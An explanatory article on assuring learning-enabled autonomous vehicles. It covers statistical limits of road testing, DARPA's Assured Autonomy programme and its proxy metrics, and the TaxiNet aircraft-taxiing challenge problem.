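# Challenge problems and proxy benchmarks for assured autonomy

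## Why autonomy programmes test on stand-in problems

Assured autonomy is the branch of engineering that deals with how much confidence a vehicle or robot deserves when it acts without a human operator. *Assurance* means justified confidence that a system meets its safety and functional requirements. Most current work in the field concerns systems with a *learning-enabled component*, a part whose behaviour was learned from data rather than programmed as rules, such as a neural network that reads camera images. Researchers seldom get to work on the machine they ultimately want to assure. They use simulators, small research vehicles, or a single network taken from a larger system, and their funding agencies set targets on these stand-ins for each phase of a programme.

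One such agency is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military. *Assured Autonomy* (Neema, 2017), a briefing for prospective contractors on the DARPA programme of the same name, uses a car's brakes to show when safety becomes difficult to assure. In manual brake-by-wire, the driver presses a pedal, a sensor reads the pedal's position and a computer converts the reading into brake force. There are few inputs, each with a known range, so an engineer can work through them. In a car that brakes by itself to avoid collisions, a camera replaces the pedal, a trained network detects whether something is in the road, and a controller that learns the car's dynamics sets how hard to brake. According to the briefing, engineers can provide safety assurance for the manual system but not for the automated one.

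Camera images make automatic braking hard to test. Even for a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, the number of possible pictures has about 24,000 digits. Nearly all of them are noise, and nobody can write down which of the rest show a pedestrian. Engineers train a network because no such list exists, which also means testers have no list to check the braking against.

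### Driving long enough

The obvious reply is to drive the car until its record speaks for it. Suppose that every trial fails with the same unknown probability $p$, and that the outcome of one trial has no bearing on the next. The chance of $n$ passes in a row is then $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives the 95% upper bound on the failure probability after $n$ trials without a failure:

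$$p_{95} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

(The 3 is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded.) Three hundred braking tests without a miss therefore support an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that if the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. This does not mean that the car is safe with 95% probability, though people tend to read it that way.

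Kalra and Paddock (2016) did this calculation for road traffic in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, treating each mile as a trial and each death as a failure. The United States had 32,719 road deaths in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles, and 3 divided by that rate is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

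Even a fleet with a true death rate 20% below that of human drivers would probably fail this test. It would average 2.4 deaths over 275 million miles, so its chance of having none is about 9%. A single death raises the distance needed for the same claim to roughly 435 million miles.

RAND's larger figure, 11 billion miles, answers a different question, although it often stands in for the smaller one. (Neema's briefing has it on the second slide, next to "500 years" and "$6B".) Here the developer wants to show that the fleet is *better* than human drivers, and deaths will happen on the way. Kalra and Paddock assumed a fleet whose true rate is 20% lower, 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles. They asked for 95% confidence, which limits the risk of declaring an equal or worse fleet to be better, and for 80% power, which is the chance that the test detects the improvement if it exists. The required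 distance is

$$n = \lambda_{\text{alt}} \left( \frac{1.645 + 0.842}{\lambda_0 - \lambda_{\text{alt}}} \right)^2$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the human rate, $\lambda_{\text{alt}}$ the fleet's assumed rate, and the two constants come from the normal distribution for 95% confidence and 80% power. The result is 11.3 billion miles. Over that distance the fleet would cause about 99 deaths and human drivers about 124, and the whole mileage serves to tell those two counts apart. A developer content with 50% power, a coin toss on detecting a real improvement, could stop at 5 billion. For a fleet only 5% better than human drivers the figure is 215 billion.

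Kalra and Paddock set out the miles for three questions and three kinds of failure:

| Question | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure-free miles to show a rate no higher than the human one | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to estimate such a rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
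| Miles to show a rate 20% better than the human one, at 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The columns matter as much as the rows. Injuries and crashes are common enough for a large fleet to measure, and deaths are not.

All of these distances assume that trials are identical and independent, but real driving does not meet that assumption. A tester learns less from a thousand miles on one sunny avenue than from the same distance spread over a thousand roads. Retraining the network also, strictly speaking, creates a new system, so the mileage count has to restart from zero.

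Ten years on, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has nearly driven RAND's first distance. It counted 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, and it reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than its benchmark for human drivers in the same areas. This is strong evidence about injuries but much weaker evidence about deaths, because Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately, as Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) points out. Testers must also define failure before they start counting. Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) describes a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell, and died after another car hit him. Whether his death ends a failure-free run depends on that definition.

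Waymo drove those miles after it had decided that its cars were ready. The company describes the mileage as retrospective validation and bases the decision to release on a separate safety case. So Kalra and Paddock's main claim, that nobody can demonstrate safety from deaths on the road *before* release, still looks right. Waymo added some 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, and at that pace it would take another half century to reach 11 billion. Builders of experimental aircraft or undersea robots have only a handful of vehicles and no paying passengers.

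Assessors can reduce the amount of test driving they need if they start with some grounds for trusting the system. Bayesian methods combine test results with a prior, a probability distribution over the failure rate that expresses what the assessor believed beforehand. Few assessors can defend a complete prior, so *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) requires only a partial one, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. From all the priors that fit this statement, it then uses the one that gives the least confidence after the test. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) assumes that learned driving software will have faults, and aims for "safe enough" rather than perfection. Before release, much of the evidence for the initial 80% confidence will have to come from tests on something other than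 the finished vehicle in traffic.

### Stand-ins, and what they stand in for

The *target platform* is the real vehicle or robot, in its real conditions of use, that somebody wants to draw a conclusion about. A *proxy* is a problem, model or measure that researchers use in its place because the real thing is too costly, rare or dangerous to test. A *challenge problem* is a defined task, with a platform, a scenario and a requirement, on which the teams in a programme must show their methods. For the self-braking car, the task might be to stop at least a metre short of a stationary obstacle when a particular model approaches it on a straight road at up to 50 kilometres per hour. A *metric* is a quantity the programme measures, and a *milestone* is the capability or score a team must reach by the end of a phase. In Assured Autonomy, for instance, one of four metrics was the share of computing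 resources safety monitoring used, and the illustrative milestone for the last phase was 10%.

In a briefing, Neema asked the teams in charge of the vehicles to write unclassified challenge problems that "abstract the key difficulties" of their platforms. Teams that wanted to develop verification tools had to bid before those problems existed, so each had to describe a challenge problem of its own as a proxy for the ones to come.

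Proxies stack in a fairly regular order. For the braking car:

```
target platform      the production car, on public roads, in any weather
      ↑
surrogate vehicle    a cheaper test car with a similar camera, on a closed track
      ↑
simulator            a rendered road and a physics model of the car
      ↑
simplified model     a few equations for speed and distance
      ↑
single component     the network alone, with a set of stored images
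```

Each step down makes testing cheaper or the mathematics easier, but leaves out part of the real problem. The surrogate vehicle has a different weight and different brakes. The simulator can run thousands of approaches overnight, which allows *falsification*, a directed search for conditions under which the system breaks its requirement. It also introduces the *simulation-to-reality gap*, the difference between a system's behaviour in simulation and on the target platform. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a workshop report by Farrell, Luckcuck, Ferrando and colleagues (2026), describes an example involving a robotic arm for catching debris in orbit. Its developers tested it against requirements covering, among other things, the choice of grasping point and the force of contact. Some requirements that appeared to hold in simulation ran into hardware limits on a physical test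 bed.

In its announcement of the programme, DARPA (2017) granted that simulation reduces the number of physical trials, but held that it offers "very little confidence" about events that are improbable and severe. The lower layers appeal partly because they allow a different kind of evidence, *formal verification*, which is mathematical proof that a model of a system meets a requirement for every case in a stated set, including the rare ones. Proof needs a model small enough to reason about, and a model of a camera and the scene it views is too large. One workaround is a *perception surrogate*, a generative model that replaces the camera and the scene. It takes the car's position and a few random numbers and produces an image for the network to process. The proof then covers the images that the surrogate can produce, but it does not show that the real camera's images are among them.

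A result at one layer therefore holds at the layer above only under certain assumptions. The proof that the car stops in time may hold only while the road is dry and the images resemble those in the training data. Evidence that depends on stated assumptions in this way is *conditional evidence*, and its assumptions have to be checked during operation. A *runtime monitor* is software that does this by observing the running system and signalling when an assumption or a safety limit is broken. An *assurance case* is a structured argument that connects a safety claim to the evidence for it. Topcu, Bliss, Cooke and colleagues (2020), in a workshop report also titled *Assured Autonomy*, concluded that such an argument is useful only in its intended context, by which they meant the environment, the assumptions in the reasoning, and the faults and threats its builders had in mind.

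### What a score is a score of

When reading a result from a proxy, it helps to know whether the property tested is open-loop or closed-loop. An *open-loop property* describes one output of a component for a given input, without the vehicle's motion. For example, the network reports the obstacle for every image in a given set. A *closed-loop property* describes the whole system over time, as the component's outputs move the vehicle and so change the component's next inputs. For example, the car stops before it touches the obstacle from any starting speed up to 50 kilometres per hour.

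Success on an open-loop test, which uses stored images, does not guarantee success on the road, or vice versa. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car covers a little under half a metre between two frames of a camera that takes 30 per second. A network that misses the obstacle in one isolated frame fails the open-loop test, but the car may still stop with room to spare. A network with an excellent average over stored images can do worse on the road. Hard braking tips the car's nose down and changes the camera's view, and if the network is poor at that tilted view, it makes errors in frame after frame while the car is braking.

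The other distinction is between two kinds of validity. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a measure captures the property it is said to measure. Comparing Waymo's raw crash counts with those of human drivers would partly measure people's readiness to report crashes, as well as how safely they drive. Waymo has to report any contact that allegedly caused damage, however slight, while most human crash data start with collisions serious enough for a police report. Waymo cites an official estimate that 60% of human drivers' property-damage crashes are never reported to the police. It therefore concentrates on injuries and airbag deployments.

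*External validity* is how far a result found in one setting holds in another. Waymo's comparison covers five metropolitan areas without appreciable snowfall, so it provides little evidence about how robotaxis would perform in a snowy city. Results can also differ between places with similar weather. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US car insurers, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo against 4.06 for human drivers over roughly 50 million Waymo miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). In Austin, however, the institute found a crash rate 4% above the human one, as Clubic reported. That gap is small and may be noise, but no one would have predicted it from the overall average.

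### Exams along the way

DARPA had earlier used public tests to encourage progress in its Grand Challenges, which were desert races for driverless vehicles. No entrant finished in 2004, and five finished in 2005. Such a race publicly demonstrates that a vehicle can complete a course once, but not how often it would fail on other courses.

Research programmes that involve several teams and run for several years need less showy checks. DARPA began asking for them under George Heilmeier, its director from 1975 to 1977. The *Heilmeier Catechism* is a set of eight questions that DARPA still applies to every proposed programme. A proposer has to explain, without jargon, what the work is meant to achieve, how it is done today and with what limits, what is new in the approach and why it should succeed, who would care, what the risks are, how much the work will cost and how long it will take. The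 eighth question is "What are the mid-term and final 'exams' to check for success?"

The mid-term exam protects the agency from paying for several years of work and learning only at the end that it failed. It also fixes the measure of success before anyone knows which measure would make the results look best, and it gives the programme manager an occasion to act. The consequences of a missed milestone depend on the contract. If later phases are optional for the agency, the manager can drop a team or move its money to a rival. The manager can also narrow the problem or quietly lower the target for the next phase. Neema's briefing lists no penalty for missing a milestone.

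It did ask bidders to propose quantitative metrics "specific to their approach", in line with the programme's objectives. This is sensible because a proof technique and a runtime monitor have no natural common measure. But it also lets bidders influence how they will be judged, and a team that expects to lose its funding over a hard proxy has an incentive to propose an easy one.

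## DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme: four metrics over three phases

DARPA invited bids for Assured Autonomy in August 2017. Abstracts were due by 6 September and full proposals by 19 October, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA asks industry to improve machine autonomy for safety-critical aircraft applications* (2017). The agency hoped to make autonomy dependable enough for uses such as unmanned aircraft flying among passenger planes, and planned to release the resulting software tools to the public.

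The programme aimed for *continual assurance*, which DARPA defines as assuring a system provisionally at design time, then monitoring, updating and re-evaluating that assurance as the system and its surroundings change. Existing methods assume that a system stops learning once it enters service. Even a vehicle whose networks stay fixed will eventually meet conditions missing from its training data, so assurance given at design time can go out of date.

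### Who did what

DARPA split the work into four technical areas. Teams in *design for assurance* were to build tools that verify or simulate a system before it enters service, and so supply most of the conditional evidence. Teams in *assurance monitoring and control* were to write runtime monitors, and learning algorithms that respect safety limits while they learn. *Dynamic assurance* meant an assurance case in software, which the vehicle re-evaluates during operation as its monitors find that assumptions hold or fail. Companies in *integration and experimentation platforms* would provide the vehicles, simulators and challenge problems.

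HRL Laboratories, a research company jointly owned by Boeing and General Motors, was one of the tool builders. *The ExACT Tools for Safe Autonomy* (2018) describes its toolkit, which is a good example of how the areas fit together. The team writes a safety specification, such as not skidding off the road. It then builds a physics model of the vehicle and proves that a vehicle which follows the algorithm and behaves like the model cannot violate the specification. The proof relies on assumptions about the road and tyres, and a runtime monitor checks whether they still hold.

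A vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second illustrates the effect of such a hypothesis. Ignoring reaction time, its braking distance is $v^2/(2\mu g)$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. With $\mu = 0.7$ the vehicle stops in 7.3 metres, and with $\mu = 0.35$ it needs 14.6. A proof that it always stops within eight metres therefore holds only on the first surface. The assurance case should give the proof less weight when the road gets slippery, and the vehicle should slow down. That requires a monitor that can estimate friction, which is difficult because a vehicle moving steadily makes little demand on its tyres, so its sensors provide little information about the available grip until it brakes hard. Designers may have to use indirect signs such as rain or temperature, in which case the monitor also relies on a proxy.

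The programme was to last four years. The first phase would spend 18 months on research and prototype tools, and the next two, of 15 months each, would scale the tools up and integrate them. In every phase, the platform teams would develop challenge problems, the tool teams would apply their methods to those problems, and both would take part in a demonstration at the end.

Neema also barred any company with a platform contract from building tools, so that no company would be tested on challenge problems it had set. According to the briefing, DARPA expected to use two platforms, to show that the methods did not depend on one kind of vehicle. Tool builders had to plan for both but include the second only as a contract option. This was an odd choice, because the second vehicle was the programme's most direct test of external validity and also the part DARPA could most easily drop.

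### A proxy for problems that did not exist yet

Each tool builder described a challenge problem "as a proxy" for the later ones. The proposal also had to give metrics for that problem and the capability milestones the team would reach by the end of each phase.

After DARPA had selected HRL, Michael Warren, HRL's principal investigator, said that the team did not know which platforms DARPA would choose, and that the toolkit could be applied to any of them. This is more plausible for the toolkit than for its results, because a new vehicle needs a new physics model, new hypotheses and a new proof. These may account for most of the difficulty.

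The rule made bidders commit to something concrete, and reviewers could see whether a method worked on at least one problem. It didn't cover what would happen when a team received a real platform problem. Suppose a team promises to verify a lane-keeping system with 40 variables by the end of phase 2, and a platform team then gives it an aircraft with a camera. If the team verifies the lane-keeper but fails on the aircraft, it has met its own milestone but contributed little to the programme. Neema asked the teams that build verification tools to demonstrate them on "appropriate portions" of the platform problems. This is realistic, since few tools can handle a whole aircraft, but someone still has to decide which portions are appropriate, and the team with the tool has an incentive to choose those its tool can handle.

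Platform criteria were mostly practical. A platform had to be relevant to the Department of Defense and either capable of autonomy or open to adding it. Other teams needed access to it, through high-fidelity simulators or surrogate vehicles if necessary. Its sensors, computing hardware and software all had to be unclassified. These conditions let universities take part and publish, and without them there might have been little public research. But they favour vehicles that are easy to share, and an unclassified problem will probably leave out some of what an adversary would exploit, even though the programme's stated goal included safety in "adversarial environments".

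Inside Defense reported in May 2018, based on an interview with Neema, that the tool builders would work with testbeds from Boeing and Northrop Grumman. Boeing's included a modified Cessna and non-flying software testbeds.

### The notional ship

Neema used an imaginary autonomous surface ship to show bidders how a challenge problem might grow over the three phases. The ship has to navigate without collisions and trail another vessel that is trying to get away. Throughout, it has to follow COLREGS, the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea.

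In phase 1 the ship has a learned classifier that recognises objects by sight and infers what other vessels can do and how they should behave under the rules. The type of vessel affects who gives way. When two power-driven vessels cross, the one with the other on its starboard side must keep clear. A power-driven vessel must also normally keep clear of a boat engaged in fishing, whichever side it is on. If the classifier mistakes a trawler for a ferry, the ship may hold its course when it ought to turn, even though its software applies the crossing rule correctly. The teams have to produce an assurance case for compliance with COLREGS and demonstrate it with software in the loop, running the ship's own software against a simulated ship and sea.

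Phase 2 adds reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error against a score, or imitation learning, in which it copies examples. The ship learns the evader's tactics and plans its own pursuit course. It must still follow COLREGS, and the demonstration is still a simulation, but a learned policy now influences the steering. A policy rewarded for staying close to the evader might learn to cut across a third ship's bow.

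In phase 3 the ship also learns the evader's dynamics and its own. The assurance case must now show that the ship trails the evader successfully, as well as that it avoids collisions. The demonstration moves to a physical surrogate.

Sailors' long-standing written rules tell a vessel to take avoiding action "in ample time", but a verification tool needs a number. If the team chooses three minutes, it can prove that the ship always turns at least three minutes before a possible collision. Mariners would have to judge whether three minutes is ample in fog or next to a loaded tanker, and the proof has good construct validity only if they would accept the number.

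The timing of the physical test is also questionable, because it first takes place in the same phase that introduces learned dynamics. If the surrogate vessel strays off course, the cause could be either the new component or the gap between simulation and reality. A cheap trial on the water in phase 1, with only the classifier, would have helped to distinguish the two.

### The metrics table

Neema's briefing gave one metric for each technical area:

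| Technical area | Metric | Current (2017) | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design for assurance | Scalability | 10+ dimensions; not applicable to learning-enabled components | 20 dimensions; 1–2 learning-enabled components (low) | 40 dimensions; 2–4 components (mid) | 100 dimensions; 4–6 components (high) |
| Assurance monitoring and control | Monitoring overhead | Not applicable | 50% | 30% | 10% |
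| Dynamic assurance | Items of conditional evidence | Not applicable | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Integration and experimentation platforms | Physical trials needed for assurance | 10,000–100,000 | 0.1 of current | 0.01 of current | 0.001 of current |

The slide is labelled "illustration purposes". The table shows how much progress DARPA wanted, but its numbers did not bind any team, because bidders were to propose their own metrics.

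**Scalability.** A dimension is one variable in the description of the system's state, such as speed or heading. If a tool divides each variable into ten intervals and checks every combination, 20 dimensions give $10^{20}$ cases, which would take more than 3,000 years to check at a billion cases per second. Checking 100 dimensions this way is infeasible. Teams can therefore reach these milestones only by exploiting structure in the problem, and the amount of structure matters more than the number of variables. For example, a system of 100 water tanks that fill independently splits into 100 easy problems, so it can be much easier to verify than a system of three variables that interact chaotically.

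A team from Collins Aerospace, Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota planned to use structure in this way. According to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, the programme's public website, their technologies included compositional reasoning about "contracts", in which an engineer specifies what a component will output as long as its inputs stay within stated limits. A tool can then check the components one at a time and combine the results. Neema's briefing has no rule for whether a system of 100 variables, split into ten parts of ten, counts as 100 dimensions or ten. Cameras make the ambiguity worse. The small greyscale picture from the braking example has 10,000 pixels, so if each counts as a dimension, the car has a hundred times as many as the final target. Replacing the camera with a perception surrogate that has a few inputs could bring the count below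 the phase 1 target. Neema asked bidders to describe the trade-off between the fidelity of their models and scalability, but the table has no row for fidelity.

A cap on monitoring overhead makes sense for a battery-powered vehicle with a modest computer. But a monitor that never raises an alarm uses almost no computing power and would meet a 10% cap. Judging a monitor requires knowing how many hazards it misses, how late it catches the others and how often it raises a false alarm. A monitor that checks ten camera frames per second and wrongly rejects one in 10,000 will interrupt the vehicle about every 17 minutes, or seven times in a two-hour mission.

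A team could count fifty items of conditional evidence by proving separately that a car stops in time from each of fifty speed ranges. A better tool might cover all the speeds in one proof, which would count as only one item.

Another, less obvious problem is that each item depends on assumptions. If a safety claim needs all its items, and the assumptions behind each hold 99% of the time, independently of the others, then ten items all hold about 90% of the time, a hundred about 37%, and a thousand about 0.004%. But if the items are independent routes to the same claim, and any one is enough, a thousand are far better than ten. A team could therefore reach the phase 3 milestone with a safety argument that is either much stronger or much more fragile than the one it had in phase 1.

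*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) proposes to measure the confidence directly. Its "assurance measures" are calculated while the system runs and give the certainty that a stated property holds. The researchers applied them to an aviation platform with an image-processing neural network and built a display for the crew who acted as safety observers. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023), which came out of an Assured Autonomy contract, quantifies the assurance of a single component using Gaussian process regression, a statistical technique that gives an uncertainty with each prediction. Unlike a tally of evidence, such a measure can fall when the evidence is poor. It also depends on the probabilistic model that produces it, and the 2020 paper leaves assuring the measures themselves to future work.

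### Ten trials

The last row has the most direct connection to safety. A thousandfold cut from 10,000–100,000 trials leaves between 10 and 100. If none of them fails, the formula for failure-free trials gives these 95% upper bounds on the probability of failure:

| Stage | Physical trials | Upper bound with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| Current (2017) | 10,000–100,000 | 0.03%–0.003% |
| Phase 1 | 1,000–10,000 | 0.3%–0.03% |
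| Phase 2 | 100–1,000 | 3%–0.3% |
| Phase 3 | 10–100 | 26%–3% |

A vehicle that fails one trial in twenty has about a 60% chance of completing ten trials without a failure, so ten such trials alone would not justify using it around people.

The rest of the evidence has to come from models. Ten thousand trials without a failure would support a claim that the failure rate is below 0.03%. To make the same claim after ten trials, a team needs proofs and simulations that provide as much evidence as the other 9,990. An assessor could treat these as prior confidence, but much of that confidence would come from verification tools that the programme was still developing.

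Ten trials are more useful if the team uses them to check its models instead of just counting passes. Each run yields a record of positions and speeds that the team can compare with the simulator's prediction. If the simulator predicts the stopping distance to within ten centimetres in ten runs on wet and dry tarmac, the team has good reason to trust it on those surfaces, but only weak reason to trust it on ice or in the rare combinations of circumstances that made simulation necessary. Neema, who considered existing model-driven design applicable only to systems without learning, wrote that the validity of its assurance is "limited only by the accuracy of models and test coverage", but those are large limits.

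### Why set such targets at all

A programme manager with many teams cannot easily rank one team's theorem against another's monitor. Once everyone agrees how to count variables, the manager can compare how many each verification tool handles over time. Overhead is easy to check because an engineer can measure it on the vehicle's computer without waiting for a rare accident.

The numbers also give teams a reason to work on larger problems. Researchers can publish a verification method with a small example, and may have little reason to spend another year making it work for a large one. In 2017 the table had no baseline for learning-enabled components, so even the one or two in phase 1 were an advance. Neema wanted the challenge problems to grow by an order of magnitude across the phases, which would have ruled out tools that work only on toy examples.

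The metrics are harder to game together than one by one. Suppose each item of conditional evidence needs its own check during operation. In phase 1, ten items share an overhead of 50%, or 5% each. In phase 3, a thousand items share 10%, or 0.01% each, so the average overhead per check has to fall by a factor of 500. The monitor that never raises an alarm would meet the overhead target but leave all thousand items unchecked.

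Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, argue that the right metric depends on what is under test and how mature it is. Mission outcome may suit a whole vehicle, while robustness to a changed environment may suit a single learned component. They also suggest that a metric that works for every approach may be preferable to one that fits a single class of algorithms. The two suggestions conflict somewhat, and Neema's table is closer to the second. That seems reasonable for managing a programme, but a team could meet the first three targets in full without anyone learning how often its vehicle would crash.

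### The first phase on land

In DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (January 2020), Neema picked out three successes from the first phase: an aircraft that taxied under its own control, an undersea vehicle that inspected structures on the seabed, and an off-road vehicle. All three demonstrations used physical vehicles, two phases earlier than the notional ship would have left the simulator. By then the programme also had platforms in three domains, one more than the briefing had anticipated.

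HRL ran the land demonstration with the US Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center on a Polaris MRZR, a light military off-road vehicle. The researchers first used their tools to compute the circumstances in which an AI system would behave unexpectedly, then recreated those scenarios in simulation and confirmed that they led to unsafe behaviour. They and the Army centre then installed the toolkit and the learned components on the MRZR, which had to follow a planned path and steer around obstacles.

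The vehicle sensed its surroundings with lidar, a laser scanner that returns a cloud of points. A learned component sorted the points into ground and non-ground so that the vehicle could identify obstacles. HRL had computer-checked safety proofs for mathematical models of its learned components, and a monitor measured how far the running system departed from the model. HRL had described this arrangement in 2018 and was now using it on a real vehicle.

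According to DARPA, HRL verified that the lidar method satisfies "mathematical correctness properties", and the method performed significantly better than a baseline system. The agency did not name the properties or the baseline, or give the size of the improvement or the number of runs. These details matter because a property of a point classifier is an open-loop property. Even if HRL had proved, for example, that the component labels every point more than 30 centimetres above the surrounding surface as non-ground, the vehicle could still stop for tall grass that it could safely drive through, or roll into a ditch, which has no points above the surface.

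The step from analysis to simulation is more impressive. HRL's tools predicted specific failures that might not have occurred in the simulator, so the simulation was a real test of the tools. By DARPA's account, however, the MRZR run tested whether the vehicle could complete its course. Staging one or two of the predicted failures on the vehicle, at low speed, would have been more informative because it would have shown whether they occurred there too.

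Neema said important work remained before the technologies would be eligible for real-world use. For phase 2 he listed maturity, scalability, better coverage of hazards, robustness to changes in the environment, and better responses when something goes wrong. Of these, only scalability has its own row in the 2017 table.

### What DARPA reported afterwards

DARPA does not appear to have published final results for the four metrics or for those the teams proposed themselves. In the slide deck *Supply Chain Dilemmas*, Scherlis (2021), director of the DARPA office that ran the programme, states its goal and shows an undersea demonstration vehicle but gives no measurements. The same deck does give a figure for another programme, which Scherlis credits with finding 103 vulnerabilities in NodeJS, a widely used software platform. In May 2022 the Pentagon's operational test office posted an entry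 on Assured Autonomy that restated the aims but reported no results.

The public output consisted mainly of tools and a research community. The Assured Autonomy Tools Portal (2021) offers design software with documentation, video demonstrations and examples, and the abstract of DARPA's *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)* lists workshops, publications and a competition for neural-network verification. Outsiders can try a tool on their own problems, which for many purposes is more useful than a score on somebody else's. But these outputs don't show whether any team verified a system with 100 dimensions or cut its physical trials by a factor of a thousand. The teams may have missed the targets, replaced them with better ones, or reported on them in documents that DARPA never released. Ellis and colleagues credited the programme with advances in formal methods and runtime monitoring, but found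 that the field had no framework for comparing how thorough and effective the various assurance techniques are.

DARPA assessed Assured Autonomy in June 2022, while the programme was still running, in *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), a call for bids on a new programme. It credited Assured Autonomy with verification tools that can "comprehensively explore" a system's behaviour, and with monitors that detect when learned components or their inputs deviate from what the designers expected, backed by recovery strategies that avoid the worst consequences. It also listed a framework for arguing, with evidence, that engineers have identified the major hazards and dealt with their causes.

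It described two problems as unsolved. First, the tools helped engineers find defects in learned components faster, but engineers could repair those defects only by retraining, which may not remove the defect or help the component handle new situations. Second, monitoring and recovery kept the vehicle safe, but brittle components triggered the fallback so often that the vehicle could fail to complete its mission.

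DARPA had a reason to stress these problems because it was asking for money and ideas to solve them with a different kind of AI. The complaint about fallback is still believable, because it reflects badly on the agency's own earlier programme and follows from how such monitors work. A vehicle that stops whenever its camera image looks unfamiliar will seldom hit anything, but it will also seldom reach its destination on an unfamiliar airfield. None of the four metrics would have revealed this problem. For example, a team could have met the 10% overhead target with a monitor that halted the vehicle every few minutes.

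## TaxiNet: steering an aircraft along a runway by camera

DARPA published little about the programme's metrics, but several teams in the programme published detailed studies of one challenge problem. In that problem, Boeing had to make an unmanned aircraft taxi along a runway using a camera. Its experimental system, TaxiNet, works in three steps.

1. A forward-facing camera on the right wing takes a picture of the runway.
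2. A neural network estimates two numbers from the picture. The *cross-track error* is the aircraft's distance to the left or right of the centreline, and the *heading error* is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the runway's.
3. A hand-written controller converts the two estimates into a steering angle.

The aircraft moves, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats. Only the network is a learning-enabled component.

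The controller can be very simple. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, studied a version in which it is a single line:

$$\phi = -0.74\,\hat{p} - 0.44\,\hat{\theta}$$

Here $\phi$ is the steering angle, $\hat{p}$ the estimated cross-track error in metres and $\hat{\theta}$ the estimated heading error in degrees. If the aircraft points straight down the runway but appears to be two metres off the centreline, the controller steers about 1.5 degrees back towards it.

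If the network always estimates the aircraft's position two metres too far to the left, the controller will steer until the estimate is zero and hold the aircraft two metres to the right of the line. Errors that change sign from one image to the next do much less harm, because the steering corrections largely cancel out. As with the braking car, the average error over stored images is therefore a poor guide to closed-loop behaviour.

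### The requirement

Boeing required TaxiNet to keep the aircraft within 1.5 metres of the centreline at all times. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) wrote this requirement in a formal logic so that software could check it on every simulated run. To vary the tests, they started the aircraft up to eight metres from the centreline in many runs. Any run starting more than 1.5 metres away would break Boeing's requirement immediately, so they weakened it to give the aircraft ten seconds to get within 1.5 metres, after which it must stay there until the run ends at 30 seconds.

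Pass or fail is a crude result, because an aircraft that strays 1.4 metres passes just as well as one that never leaves the line. The researchers therefore used a *robustness value*, written $\rho$, which measures how far a run is from breaking the requirement. For Boeing's original version it is

$$\rho = 1.5 - \max_t |p(t)|$$

where $p(t)$ is the true cross-track error at time $t$. A run that strays 1.2 metres scores 0.3, and one that strays four metres scores −2.5. For the weakened version, the maximum covers only the last 20 seconds. With such a number, a search program can tell that one passing run came closer to failure than another, and try similar conditions next.

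On the runway that Katz and colleagues used, the edges are ten metres from the centreline, so an aircraft can exceed the 1.5-metre limit by several metres and still be on the tarmac. Fremont and colleagues therefore also counted the runs in which the aircraft left the runway.

### Four thousand simulated runs

Boeing gave the researchers at Berkeley the network without telling them which images it had learned from, so they could not aim at known gaps in its training. (Boeing told them after the first round of experiments. They then trained their own copy and repeated everything, and the published figures come from this second round.)

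The VerifAI toolkit generated scenes, ran them in the commercial flight simulator X-Plane and recorded $\rho$ for each. X-Plane drew the camera's pictures and modelled the aircraft's motion. Six parameters defined a scene: the aircraft's position across the runway, its position along it, its heading, the type of cloud, the amount of rain and the time of day. The aircraft could start anywhere in the first 2,000 metres, pointing up to 30 degrees away from the runway's direction, at any time between 6 am and 6 pm.

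In more than 4,000 randomly drawn runs, TaxiNet met the weakened requirement 55.2% of the time. The aircraft left the runway in 9.1% of the runs.

Both percentages depend on the mix of scenes. Few real taxi runs begin eight metres off the centreline at an angle of 30 degrees, and the same network would have scored better from starts closer to the centreline and at smaller angles. The percentages are useful for comparing versions of the network, but not for estimating how often a real aircraft would leave the runway.

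The recorded values were more useful for finding causes. Fremont and colleagues plotted $\rho$ against position along the runway and found similar performance everywhere except between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres, where the aircraft went about 30 metres off course. The airport map showed a second runway crossing the first at about 1,450 metres. Neither the centreline nor the edge markings were clearly visible in pictures from that spot.

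The aircraft's own shadow was another cause of TaxiNet's errors, and it was harder to find. TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning, but also between 2 and 3 pm on cloudless days, when the pictures are bright and clear. Dark clouds made it worse at 8 am and better at 2 pm. The researchers compared pictures from different hours and noticed that the shadow enters the frame shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon, but is faint under cloud.

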